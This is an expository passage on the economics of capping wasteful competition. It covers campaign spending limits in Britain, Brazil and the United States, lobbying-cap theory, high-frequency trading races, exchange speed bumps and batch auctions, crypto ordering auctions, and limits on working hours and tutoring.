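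The cost per vote fell from almost 19 shillings in 1880 to less than 5 in 1885. Much of that drop came from a larger electorate. A reform in 1884 gave the vote to most male rural workers, and the number of voters rose from about 3 million to 5.7 million. Total reported spending, a better guide, fell by about 40 percent, from £1.7 million to £1.0 million.

The fall continued over the next century. *It Takes Money to Make MPs* (Cagé and Dewitte, 2019) traces British campaign spending from 1857 to 2017. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, Cagé and Dewitte report that an election cost candidates as much as 20,000 average adult incomes in the 19th century and about 500 in recent years. They consider the limits a key reason for the fall. However, candidates used 75 percent of their limit on average between 1885 and 1911 and only a third of it recently, so most candidates today would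 probably spend no more if the limit disappeared.

One reason is that competition moved to the national parties, which the 1883 Act did not cover. In 1997 the Conservatives and Labour together spent about £54 million on their national campaigns. A law passed in 2000 capped national spending too, and in the 2001 election the two parties spent about £24 million. Britain also limits spending by outside campaigners and bans paid political advertising on television and radio, which leaves fewer ways to spend money on a campaign.

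The national cap stayed at £30,000 for each seat a party contested until November 2023, when the Conservative government raised it to £54,010 to make up for inflation. For a party contesting every seat in Great Britain, the total rose from £19 million to £34 million. Labour spent about £30 million on the 2024 election and the Conservatives about £24 million. Together they spent almost 90 percent more than in 2019, while prices had risen by about a quarter. Labour's strong position in the polls helped it raise money, but neither party could legally have spent as much under the old cap.

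Local spending limits are now small compared with national ones. In 2024 a candidate in a county constituency could spend £11,390 plus 12 pence per voter in the final weeks, which comes to £19,790 for 70,000 voters. The candidate's party could spend nearly three times as much per seat on its national campaign.

### Comparing places with different limits

Spending can fall after a new limit for other reasons, so the best studies compare places where the limit changed by different amounts. Fouirnaies collected the spending returns of more than 58,000 British candidates and used reforms in 1917, 1929 and 1948 that cut limits more in counties than in boroughs. If limits matter, county contests should have changed more than borough contests after each reform. Liberal, Conservative and Labour ministers introduced one reform each, so the cuts are less likely to have been designed to help a particular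 party. MPs justified the cuts by citing better rural transport, which might have changed elections by itself. However, the results held when Fouirnaies allowed counties and boroughs to follow separate trends.

In 2018 prices, the average limit over the whole period was £38,000. When a limit rose by £10,000, the average candidate spent about £4,300 more, and all candidates in the constituency together spent about £6,900 more. About one fewer candidate stood for every 27 constituencies. Lower limits therefore reduced total spending even though they attracted more candidates.

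Higher limits also helped sitting MPs, raising their share of the vote by about 1.5 percentage points for each extra £10,000. In a second comparison, which followed the same politicians before and after they won a seat, the advantage of holding the seat grew by only 0.2 points. Both effects are positive, but the larger one may partly reflect fewer or weaker challengers. Fouirnaies later extended the data to 2019 and found that most of the additional money went on advertising and that higher limits mainly hurt Labour.

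Brazil provides a cleaner comparison, over a much shorter period. It first limited spending in mayoral elections in 2016. In towns where the biggest spender in 2012 had spent more than about 143,000 reais, the limit was 70 percent of what that candidate had spent. Elsewhere it was 100,000 reais. The two rules would have given the same limit at the dividing line, but the authorities adjusted them for inflation over different periods, so the limit jumped there from about 108,000 to 134,000 reais. Towns just on either side of the line were otherwise much alike. Comparing them, instead of comparing 2016 with 2012, also avoids confusing the effect of the limits with that of a ban on corporate donations, which Brazil introduced between the two elections.

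*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) found that the stricter limit attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average and relied less on their own money. The limit also made mayors less likely to win re-election, but it did not noticeably improve health or education in the short run.

Both studies rely on candidates' declared spending. The model behind them also includes informal spending outside the cap. In the model, a stricter cap still reduces total campaigning as long as informal spending buys less support than the same amount of declared spending. This assumption seems reasonable for cash payments and favours, but neither study can measure them.

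### How a cap can raise total spending

*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) contains the best-known theoretical warning about caps. It models lobbying as an all-pay auction, where the biggest spender always wins. Suppose two lobbyists want the same government contract, which is worth 10 to one and 6 to the other. The weaker lobbyist will never spend more than 6, so the stronger one can guarantee a win by spending 6. The weaker lobbyist therefore stays out 40 percent of the time, and the stronger one can usually win for much less. Both vary their spending unpredictably, because a rival could beat a predictable amount by spending slightly more.

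With a cap of 2.9, the stronger lobbyist can no longer outspend the weaker one. If both spend 2.9, each has an even chance of winning. The weaker lobbyist values that chance at 3, so it now gains by competing fully every time.

| Cap | Stronger side spends | Weaker side spends | Total | Stronger side's chance of winning | Expected gains (stronger, weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 on average | 1.8 on average | 4.8 | 70% | 4.0, 0 |
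| 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 50% | 2.1, 0.1 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% | 3.0, 1.0 |

A cap between 3 and 6 leaves average spending unchanged, a cap between 2.4 and 3 raises it, and only a cap below 2.4 lowers it. With a cap of 2, the two lobbyists together spend 0.8 less on average, but the contract goes more often to the one who values it less, so their combined gain stays at 4.

A low cap can also attract new competitors. A third lobbyist who valued the contract at 5.4 would stay out of the uncapped contest. Under a cap of 1.7, all three would spend the maximum, for a total of 5.1. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* found something similar in American states, where caps on contributions from political action committees (groups that collect money for campaigns) increased the number of committees unless the caps were very strict. But it gives a different explanation, which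 is that a moderate cap makes lobbying more profitable by strengthening a lobby's bargaining position with a politician.

The warning applies less well to elections, because the biggest spender often loses. Tullock's model, in which a cap does not raise total spending, fits them better. The British and Brazilian results are also evidence against the warning. Che and Gale note that spending on congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, under American contribution limits, but they do not treat this as proof because much else had changed. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that even in an all-pay auction, a lower cap reduces the total spending one should expect before knowing how much each side values the prize. Legislators usually don't know this when they set a cap for many future contests.

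Che and Gale also assumed that nobody could exceed the cap. Kaplan and Wettstein drop this assumption in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*. They cite Ehud Barak's party, which won the 1999 Israeli election and then paid a fine of $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance laws. If both lobbyists can exceed the cap at the same extra cost, whoever is willing to bear the higher total cost still wins. Suppose the cap is 2.9 and each unit spent above it brings a fine of one unit. The stronger lobbyist wins 70 percent of the time and the total outlay is 4.8, as without a cap, but about 4.2 goes on lobbying and 0.6 on fines. The state can use the fines, but if the lobbyists instead evade the cap by less efficient means, the extra cost may benefit nobody.

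In reply, Che and Gale (2006) agree that fines leave total costs unchanged, but show that a cap still raises costs if it weakens the stronger side more than the weaker one. A good fundraiser relies on money, so a cap may force it to switch to rallies or letter-writing, at which it is no better than its rival. The cap may barely affect the weaker side, which relied less on money. The two sides are then more evenly matched and compete harder. Prison sentences can have the same effect, because they are equally bad for both sides, whereas a good fundraiser can pay a fine more easily.

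### How the American limits eroded

In 1974 Congress capped spending by candidates for federal office and by outsiders who supported them. The Supreme Court struck down these caps in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The Court kept the limits on contributions to candidates, since a large gift might buy a favour. It also let the government offer public money to presidential candidates who agreed to a spending limit.

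Every major-party nominee from 1976 to 2004 accepted this bargain for the general election. In 2008 the grant was $84.1 million. John McCain accepted it, but Barack Obama declined and raised $150 million in September alone. No major-party nominee has accepted the grant since 2008.

The two-rival contest with a prize of 100 shows why the bargain broke down. Suppose the state gives each rival who accepts the limit the 10 it may spend. A rival who accepts expects to gain 50. One who declines has to raise its own money and can expect to gain at most 46.8, by spending 21.6, so both accept. But if one rival can raise money at half the usual cost, it can expect to gain about 60 by declining, so it declines. The other, still limited to 10, then has a 22 percent chance of winning. Obama's millions of small donors, many of whom gave online, had made fundraising much cheaper for him than for earlier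 candidates.

Arizona tried to protect candidates who stayed within a voluntary limit by giving them more public money when opponents or outside groups outspent them. The Supreme Court struck this down in 2011, reasoning that it penalised the opponents for speaking. Seattle instead releases candidates from their limit when the other side's spending passes it. This works like the escalator clauses in the 1936 naval treaty, but it removes the limit in the most expensive contests, where the limit would save the most money.

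Donors could also spend money through outside groups. *Buckley* had already allowed individuals to spend as much as they liked if they did not coordinate with a candidate. In *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court extended this freedom to corporations and unions, and two months later an appeals court removed the limits on donations to groups that only spend independently. These groups became known as super PACs.

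In 2026 outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, more than the $3.33 billion that the candidates raised, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), which draws on official filings. The 25 largest individual donors to these groups gave at least $1.03 billion. Political advertising of all kinds, including for state and local races, cost more than $12 billion, the first time a midterm exceeded a presidential cycle, according to Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026).

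During that campaign, the Supreme Court also struck down the federal limits on what a party could spend in coordination with its candidates, for example on an advertisement they planned together. On 30 June, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), six of the nine justices ruled that these limits violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The 2026 limit for a party's national committee had been between $65,300 and $130,600 for a House candidate and up to $4.07 million for a Senate candidate.

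Defenders of the limits, including the Democratic Party's national committees, argued that the limits stopped donors from evading the contribution caps. A donor may give a candidate $3,500 per election but a national party committee $44,300 a year, which the party could then spend on that candidate. The majority replied that other rules already forbid donors to direct such gifts to a particular candidate and require parties to publish what they receive. It added that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates and that no evidence of this kind of corruption had emerged. Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that donors would now route money through parties to get around the contribution caps, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down caps on political party spending with candidates* (2026).

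The ruling may not raise total spending much, because parties could already spend without limit as long as they did not coordinate. It matters more because it restricts the reasons a legislature can give for a limit. Congress passed the limits in 1974 partly to reduce wasteful spending, which the Supreme Court called a "flatly impermissible basis for restricting speech". The Court also rejected limits meant to level the contest, and accepts only the aim of preventing bribery or its appearance. An American legislature therefore cannot cap campaign spending on the ground that rivals' efforts cancel out, even with strong evidence that they do.

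### Spending as speech

The Court reasoned that because reaching voters costs money, a spending cap reduces how many issues a campaign can raise, how fully it can discuss them and how many people hear it. On this view, being outspent is not a harm that the law may prevent, since the rival has only spoken more. Frank's case for limits depends on the opposite view, that lowering someone's relative standing can be a real injury.

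Canada's Supreme Court took a position closer to Frank's in *Harper v. Canada* (2004). It upheld spending limits on outside groups partly because the wealthy could otherwise drown out everyone else.

Much of what opposing sides spend on an election can cancel out. In the United States in 2026, outside groups spent $1.91 billion to help Republicans and $1.71 billion to help Democrats, a split of 53 to 47. If both sides had spent half as much in every race, the split would have been the same and they would have saved $1.8 billion. But voters also learn from advertisements. They learn much more from the first advertisement for an unknown challenger than from the hundredth, so they would lose little information under a high cap but could lose a lot under a very low one.

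Critics also suspect that politicians will set caps to protect their own seats. Research on American elections since the 1970s has often found that challengers gain more votes than incumbents from the same extra spending, because voters already know the incumbent. The British and Brazilian studies found that stricter limits hurt incumbents, which is good evidence that caps at the levels those countries chose do not protect them. A much lower cap might still help incumbents by keeping challengers unknown.

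Limits on spending by non-candidates are the hardest to defend, although a cap on candidates does little without them. Britain used to let non-candidates spend only £5 on promoting or opposing a candidate in a constituency. Prosecutors charged Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner, under this rule after she distributed leaflets about candidates' views before the 1992 election. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that such a low limit violated her freedom of expression. Parliament kept the rule but raised the limit to £500.

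## Speed bumps and batch auctions on trading exchanges

Rather than try to hold down spending, as campaign limits do, exchanges have mostly tried to change what traders gain from it. They can do this because their rules determine how much a trader gains by being faster. On most exchanges, a computer processes orders one at a time as they arrive, so a lead of a few millionths of a second can win a trade.

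### Why the first order wins

Trading firms post quotes, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a stated price. They earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. Suppose ten equally fast firms are watching a share worth $100, and one of them offers to sell it at $100.01. Public news then raises its value to $100.05. The quoting firm tries to cancel its stale quote while the other nine try to buy at the old price, for a profit of 4 cents a share. Each of the ten messages is equally likely to arrive first, so the quoting firm loses nine times in ten, even though it reacted as quickly as the others.

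Traders call picking off stale quotes sniping, or latency arbitrage. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace the contest for speed to exchanges processing orders continuously and one at a time. A firm that expects to lose money on stale quotes widens its spread to cover the losses, which makes trading more expensive for everyone else. In their model, firms invest in speed until their spending equals the total available to win, and investors bear the whole cost through wider spreads, whereas Tullock's rivals paid for their own wasted effort.

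The data behind the argument cover two instruments that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Their prices move almost perfectly together over an hour but are practically uncorrelated over a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), because one moves before the other. A firm can profit from the delay by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. In a 2013 draft of the paper, Budish and colleagues estimated that these opportunities were worth about $75 million a year. As firms adopted faster equipment, the median opportunity shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, so a firm had to be faster to capture it. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded.

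Such equipment can become obsolete quickly. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within three years, microwave links had cut it to 8.5.

### What the races cost investors

Ordinary market data include completed trades but not failed attempts, so for years nobody could count the races. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. The messages included orders that arrived too late to trade and cancellations that arrived after someone had already traded against the quote. They identified races by finding bursts of messages in which some succeeded and others failed.

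The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, and random variation in the exchange's computers decided the result. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22 percent of trading volume. Six firms won 82 percent of the races.

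Race profits averaged 0.42 basis points across all trading, or 42 pence on a trade of £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of trading in one city. It measures the profits from the races, not what firms spend to win them, though the two are equal in the 2015 model.

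Electronic trading has made buying and selling shares much cheaper since the 1990s, as defenders of fast traders point out. The London results are compatible with that, but they suggest that trading could be cheaper still.

### How a batch auction blunts a head start

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges switch to batch auctions, held for example every 100 milliseconds. A firm that reacts 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rivals would then have an advantage only when news arrives in the 0.1 milliseconds during which it can still respond before the auction and they cannot. That is 0.1 percent of the interval. If the news arrives earlier, everyone can respond in time, and if it arrives later, nobody can. In continuous trading, the same edge matters for every piece of news. If news is equally likely to arrive at any moment, an edge that earned $75 million a year in continuous trading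 would earn about $75,000 with batch auctions.

Even that remainder shrinks if several firms have the same speed advantage. Suppose the quote at $100.01 is stale because the share is now worth $100.05, and two fast firms have seen the news in time. The auction does not favour the earlier order, so each firm must outbid the other, and they push the price up towards $100.05. The slow seller then gets nearly the full value. The firms still compete, but by offering better prices, which benefits the investors they trade with.

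A batch auction therefore comes close to limiting only the effort that cancels out, which is hard to do, as discussed in the first section. A firm can still earn money by forecasting a company's profits better than others, but not by reading the same headline five microseconds sooner. Batch auctions would also suit other markets where buyers tend to take the first offer they receive, as some AI shopping agents do.

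Laboratory evidence supports the theory. Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas (2020) had volunteers trade in a simulated market where they could pay for a faster connection. They sniped less and spent less on speed with batch auctions than with continuous trading. Trading costs were also lower, and spreads varied less from moment to moment. The experiment cannot show what would happen if traders could move to a rival exchange, and professional firms would search harder than volunteers for weaknesses in the rules.

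Taiwan's stock exchange moved in the opposite direction, from batch auctions to continuous trading. It had run batch auctions throughout the trading day, shortening the interval in stages to five seconds. On 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading, keeping auctions for the opening and the close. The exchange wanted faster trades and rules closer to those of other large markets, and the change also let it introduce new order types. The move shows that investors and exchanges can find batches inconvenient, but five seconds is 50 times the interval that Budish and his colleagues suggest. The switch also came during the pandemic crash, when trading costs were unusually high everywhere, so we can learn little about batching by simply comparing costs before and after it.

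### Equal delays, random delays and one-sided delays

A speed bump is a smaller change because the exchange still trades continuously. The best-known one belongs to IEX, an American exchange that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a coil of fibre-optic cable. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) points out that delaying everyone equally does not stop traders from racing to reach the exchange first, because a firm that enters the coil 5 microseconds ahead of a rival also leaves it 5 microseconds ahead.

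IEX protects many of its orders by updating their prices during the delay. These orders are pegged, meaning that the exchange keeps their price in line with the best price elsewhere. When prices move on other exchanges, IEX receives the new prices directly and adjusts the pegged orders without sending the change through the coil. IEX has usually replaced the stale price by the time a sniper's order emerges. The owner of a pegged order doesn't need fast equipment, because the exchange updates the price automatically.

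ParFX, a currency trading platform that opened in 2013, held each order for a random time between 20 and 80 milliseconds. If two firms each send one order and one is a millisecond ahead, the faster firm wins only about 52 percent of the time, so its lead is worth very little. Lotteries for research grants also reduce the value of a small lead.

A firm can get around random delays by sending more orders. If each order's delay is random and independent, a firm that sends ten copies of an order against a rival's one will have the earliest order 91 percent of the time. Firms then compete on the number of orders they send instead of on speed. EBS, an older currency platform, avoided this by collecting messages for a few milliseconds and then taking one from each firm in random order, so extra copies did not improve a firm's chances. This works only if the platform knows which messages come from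 the same firm.

A third kind of speed bump delays orders that would trade against a quote but not the messages that cancel one. A delay of one millisecond, for example, would give the quoting firm that much of a head start over all nine snipers in the race over the stale quote at $100.01. Such races are usually decided by 5 to 10 microseconds, so this would be more than enough to win. The delay also lets the firm withdraw quotes for other reasons, as investors in Canada found.

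### Toronto's experiment

On 21 September 2015 the Toronto exchange Alpha began holding incoming orders for a random 1 to 3 milliseconds. Firms that paid a higher fee could post or cancel quotes without the delay if the quotes were large enough. Alpha also started paying those who traded against quotes and charging those who posted them, which attracted brokers acting for small investors.

Large investors usually split an order among several exchanges because no single exchange has enough shares on offer. Suppose a fund wants 5,000 shares and finds 4,000 on other exchanges and 1,000 on Alpha. The orders for the 4,000 execute at once, while the order to Alpha is delayed. A fast firm quoting on Alpha can see the trades elsewhere, infer that a large investor is buying, and cancel its quote before the delayed order arrives. The fund then has to buy its last 1,000 shares at a higher price. The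 delay therefore gives the quoting firm time to react to the investor's own order as well as to public news.

Chen and colleagues found that fast firms quoting on Alpha did this. Alpha received more of the small, harmless orders, which left firms quoting on other exchanges with more of the large ones that move prices. Those firms widened their spreads, and the average gap between the best buying and selling prices across the four main exchanges rose by 0.24 cents. The number of shares on offer at the best price rose by 17 percent, but some of these disappeared when investors tried to buy them.

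Speed also became more valuable on Alpha. On a competing exchange with almost the same fees and no delay, fast quoting firms earned 0.49 cents a share more than slow ones. On Alpha they earned 1.61 cents a share more, because a firm had to react in under a millisecond to use its exemption. The rule was meant to protect quotes from fast traders, but it created a new speed contest among the firms that post quotes.

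*Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), a Bank of Canada study, however, found no evidence that Alpha's redesign affected trading costs across Canada. Some heavy users of Alpha had more of their orders filled, in larger sizes, but at slightly worse prices. Alpha changed its fees and its delay on the same day, so their effects are hard to separate. Chen and colleagues have the better method for doing so. They found that Alpha and the competing exchange gave nearly the same results whenever no exempt quotes were present, and that costs did not rise for similar American shares. The evidence that the delay helped fast quoting firms is therefore strong, but the delay's effect on total costs remains disputed.

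A theoretical model also predicts that a delay on one exchange affects trading on others. In *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity and Price Discovery*, Brolley and Cimon find that traders with better information leave the exchange with the delay for the conventional exchange. Spreads then narrow on the exchange they leave and widen on the one they join. Part of the improvement on one exchange may therefore be a cost moved to another, so a regulator should judge a speed bump by costs across the whole market.

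Alpha eventually stopped randomizing its delay. From 17 July 2023 it held orders for exactly one millisecond, while large enough quotes continued to bypass the delay, according to TMX Group's *TSX Alpha Exchange Receives Regulatory Approval Regarding its Static Order Processing Delay* (2023). With a fixed delay, a broker can send Alpha its part of a large order one millisecond early so that all the parts arrive together. An analysis by the exchange's owner, TSX (2023), reports that after the change institutions traded 87 percent of the shares they tried to buy or sell on Alpha, up from 75 percent. For small investors the figure rose from 86 to 91 percent. Firms posting quotes did somewhat worse, as one would expect if they had less warning of large orders.

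### What regulators refused and what they allowed

American regulators have been wary of one-sided delays. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a 350-microsecond delay that approved quoting firms could avoid. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved it on 18 October 2017, but the commissioners put it on hold eight days later, and it never took effect. The consultancy Greenwich believes the main obstacle was a rule protecting displayed quotes, which generally bars brokers from trading at a worse price while a better protected quote is available elsewhere. If a quote's owner could withdraw it while a broker's order was still waiting, the rule would oblige brokers to seek prices they might not get. Canada had avoided this problem by removing Alpha's quotes from its own version of the rule.

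In February 2020 the SEC also rejected a plan by the exchange company Cboe for a four-millisecond delay on orders that trade against quotes on one of its exchanges. The year before, the regulator of American futures markets had let ICE Futures go ahead with a similar three-millisecond delay for gold and silver contracts.

IEX has had more success getting its designs approved. The SEC approved it as an exchange in 2016, and a federal appeals court later upheld one of its order types that adjusts automatically when prices elsewhere are moving. In September 2025 the SEC approved IEX Options, an exchange for contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. In its approval order, the SEC describes a short delay on incoming orders and quotes that supports an optional tool to protect registered market makers, the firms that commit to posting quotes. Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge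 to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* reports that the SEC acknowledged the design would directly benefit some of these firms over other participants.

Citadel Securities, one of the largest high-speed trading firms, challenged the approval in court. It disputed that latency arbitrage exists in options markets and argued that the exchange would discriminate unfairly. A three-judge panel ruled against the firm on 29 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026). The judges accepted that latency arbitrage costs investors more than $5 billion a year, according to the opinion reproduced in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026).

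Regulators may find IEX's design easier to accept because the exchange adjusts prices by a published formula. On Alpha, and in the Chicago plan, each quoting firm decided when to withdraw its quotes, so a firm could use its head start to avoid a genuine investor. IEX's formula can still misidentify stale prices, but regulators can read and test it.

IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, too recently for useful results. Its parent exchange, IEX, now handles more than 4 percent of American share trading and about 8.5 percent of the trading on exchanges, according to OCC (2026), the company that clears American options trades. IEX's share of the whole market has grown from about 2 percent in 2017, but most American share trading still takes place without a speed bump. NYSE American copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019 after losing business.

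### Why exchanges keep selling speed

None of the large American exchanges has adopted batch auctions, even though the large savings they could offer investors should attract customers. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) summarises work by Eric Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim on why. American exchanges all trade the same shares, and investors can easily compare their prices, so competition has driven trading fees down to about a hundredth of a cent per share on each side of a trade. The exchanges instead make their money by selling speed, through faster data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own, which brings in more than $1 billion a year.

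In the model, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions attracts trading and earns a profit. Investors have no reason to wait for others, since they can send an order wherever the price is best. But rivals can easily copy the design. Once several exchanges use batch auctions, competition drives their fees to zero, and none of them can sell speed any more.

Suppose each exchange earns 10 a year from selling speed. The first to switch earns 20 for one year, then its rivals copy it and everyone earns nothing. An exchange that expects to be in business for more than two years does better by not switching. The exchanges are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, like rivals who keep to a cap, except that here their restraint keeps the traders' race going. They need no secret agreement, since each can foresee that its rivals would copy a switch.

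The trading firms that win most races have a similar interest. Budish notes that the cost per trade is too small for ordinary investors to worry about, while a few firms stand to lose billions of dollars. Requiring all exchanges to use batch auctions would solve the problem. Based on the model, a smaller intervention might be enough if it made the first switch profitable. In the example, a rule that barred rivals from copying the design for several years would give the first exchange more than one year's profit from it.

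European experience offers some support for the idea that regulation can push trading into batch auctions. Since 2015 Cboe's European business has run auctions that last at most a tenth of a second, alongside its continuous market. They grew quickly in 2018, when new European Union rules capped trading in dark pools, which are venues that hide orders until they execute. Traders who could no longer use dark pools moved some of their business to the auctions, although avoiding snipers was probably not their main reason.

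### Auctions among crypto trading programs

Almost all the competitors in some cryptocurrency markets are programs. They watch for price differences and for other people's pending trades, which are often publicly visible before they execute. In a sandwich attack, a program detects a pending purchase of a token, buys the token first to push up the price, and sells it as soon as the victim has bought at the higher price. The order in which the network processes the trades determines who profits, so programs compete for position through speed, fees and repeated attempts.

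CoW Protocol, a trading system that began on the Ethereum network, uses batch auctions to make a trade's place in the order of execution much less valuable. It collects users' orders into batches, and programs called solvers propose ways to fill them. A solver can match users with each other or trade on outside exchanges, and the auction favours proposals that give users the best prices. Everyone trading the same pair of tokens in the same direction within a batch gets the same price. Solvers must also deliver the prices they promised, so if someone attacks their outside trades, they bear the loss rather than the user.

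Studies of similar systems suggest that users gain modestly. Brad Bachu, Xin Wan and Ciamac Moallemi (2024) found that auctions on the trading services 1inch and Uniswap improved prices by an average of 4 to 5 basis points, or $4 to $5 on a $10,000 trade. Larger trades attracted more competition and accounted for most of the gain. These services auctioned orders individually, so the result supports making programs compete on price but doesn't show whether batching helps.

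Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, began selling priority in April 2025 through a system called Timeboost. Before that, it processed transactions in the order they arrived, and traders opened huge numbers of connections to its servers in the hope that one would be quicker. Now programs submit sealed bids every minute for an express lane, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. For the next minute, the winner's transactions go through immediately, while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds, a delay too long to make up with faster cables.

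In principle, the auction turns wasted spending into revenue. If being first for a minute is worth $100 to one program and $80 to another, the first program wins the auction and pays $80 to the organisation that governs Arbitrum, instead of both spending similar sums on equipment. But the price depends on the second-highest bid. If the lane is worth $20 to the second bidder, the winner pays $20 and keeps the other $80.

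Timeboost made small differences in speed matter less, but its early results were disappointing. Johnnatan Messias and Christof Ferreira Torres (2025) studied 151,000 auctions and more than 11.5 million express-lane transactions from April to July 2025. Two bidders won over 90 percent of the auctions, which gave them most of the advantage of being first, and revenue fell as competition weakened. About 22 percent of the express-lane transactions failed, which suggests that programs were still sending many speculative transactions. Attempts to resell time in the lane to other traders also collapsed, partly because the service was unreliable.

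## Limits on working hours, study hours and shop opening

States have limited how long people work, study and keep shops open, partly because one competitor's longer hours put pressure on the rest. They have done so even though no regulator has the kind of control over these hours that an exchange has over orders, which it can delay because they all pass through its computers.

### How hours become a signal

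Working hours become a contest when employers cannot see how able or committed people are and judge them by their hours instead. George Akerlof described the mechanism in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976). In his example, workers on an assembly line share the value of what they produce. Able workers choose a faster line than they would like because the pace keeps out less able workers, who would reduce their pay.

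Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor found a similar contest in large law firms (*Rat Race Redux*, 1996). Partners share the firm's income, so each wants the others to be naturally hard-working. When deciding which junior lawyers (associates) to promote, they therefore look closely at how many hours each has billed to clients.

Suppose half of a firm's associates are eager and half are ordinary, and promotion is worth 60 to each. Every weekly hour beyond 45 leaves an eager associate worse off by 4 and an ordinary one by 6, even after extra pay equal to the value of the work. An ordinary associate would work up to ten extra hours to pass as eager. An eager one must therefore work slightly more than 55 hours to stand out, and so loses about 40 of the 60 gained from promotion.

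With a cap of 45 hours, the firm can no longer tell eager associates from ordinary ones. If it promotes half of the associates at random, each expects to gain 30. Before the cap, eager associates expected to gain 20 and ordinary ones nothing. But half of the new partners are now ordinary. The cap does more good than harm only if the difference in value to the firm between an eager partner and an ordinary one is less than 80.

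Landers and her colleagues collected data from two large firms. According to Robert Frank, they asked associates to compare their situation with one in which everyone's hours and pay fell by 10 percent, and an overwhelming majority preferred the cut. The question was hypothetical but well chosen, because cutting hours makes an associate look less committed only if the others don't cut theirs too.

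In a later online survey, the ABA Journal, a magazine for American lawyers, asked associates whether they would work fewer hours for less pay. Most of those who wanted shorter hours would have accepted an equal percentage cut in pay, according to Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007). The 2,377 respondents chose to take part, so they may have been more tired of their hours than other associates. Their answers suggest that many lawyers dislike long hours, but not that rivalry causes those hours, because the survey did not ask about colleagues.

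### The 48-hour week and the 80-hour week

European Union law limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime, usually measured over four months. Member states may let individual workers opt out of the limit, and Britain did so when it introduced the rule in 1998. The European Commission reported in 2003 that about a third of British workers had signed opt-outs, roughly twice the share who worked more than 48 hours a week.

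Letting individuals opt out makes sense if a limit is meant to protect workers from a demanding employer, but it undermines a limit meant to restrain competition among workers. Eager associates would sign an opt-out to stand out, and colleagues who refused would then look ordinary. The law forbids employers to punish a refusal, but an associate can rarely prove that they were denied a promotion because they refused. Very long weeks became less common in Britain after 1998, but because so many workers opted out, the limit probably explains only part of the fall.

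In 2019 the EU's highest court made limits on working hours easier to verify by requiring employers to have a system for measuring each worker's daily hours. Such a system works well for factory shifts but much less well for time spent answering emails at home.

Since 2003, the body that accredits American training programmes for doctors has limited trainees to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. Individual trainees cannot opt out, and they cannot easily leave for a programme outside the rules because they need accredited training to practise. But trainees mostly report their own hours, and a programme that breaks the limit can lose its accreditation, which would harm the trainees who reported honestly.

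Many trainees therefore break the rules or misreport their hours. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2006) found that 84 percent of first-year trainees exceeded the limits in at least one month of that year. In a survey by Brian Drolet and colleagues (2013), about 43 percent of trainees admitted falsifying their hours.

The effects of shorter shifts on patients depend on how hospitals handle the remaining work. In a 2004 trial in intensive care units, Landrigan and colleagues found that first-year trainees made 36 percent more serious errors on the traditional schedule of very long shifts than on a shorter one. But in their 2020 trial in six children's units, trainees made more errors on the shorter shifts, apparently because each had more patients to look after. The limit had moved work from longer hours into busier ones, rather than moving competition elsewhere.

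Karl Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 117 surgical programmes to keep the usual limits on shift length or to drop them. Rates of death or serious complications were almost the same, at 9.0 and 9.1 percent. Both groups kept the 80-hour week, so the trial did not test the weekly cap.

### Evening curfews and a ban on tutoring

Private tutoring is partly a contest for rank, since good universities and schools admit a limited number of pupils. South Korea banned most of it in 1980, but its Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000. Seoul now makes private academies close at 10 pm, a rule the court upheld in 2009. That year the government began paying members of the public to report academies that broke the rules.

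Hoon Choi and Álvaro Choi (2016) compared pupils in regions with different closing times for academies and found that the curfew did not significantly reduce the time or money that families spent on tutoring. High-school pupils made more use of private lessons and other kinds of tutoring that the curfew did not cover. Korean families spent a record 29.2 trillion won (about $20 billion) on private education in 2024, even though the number of pupils was falling.

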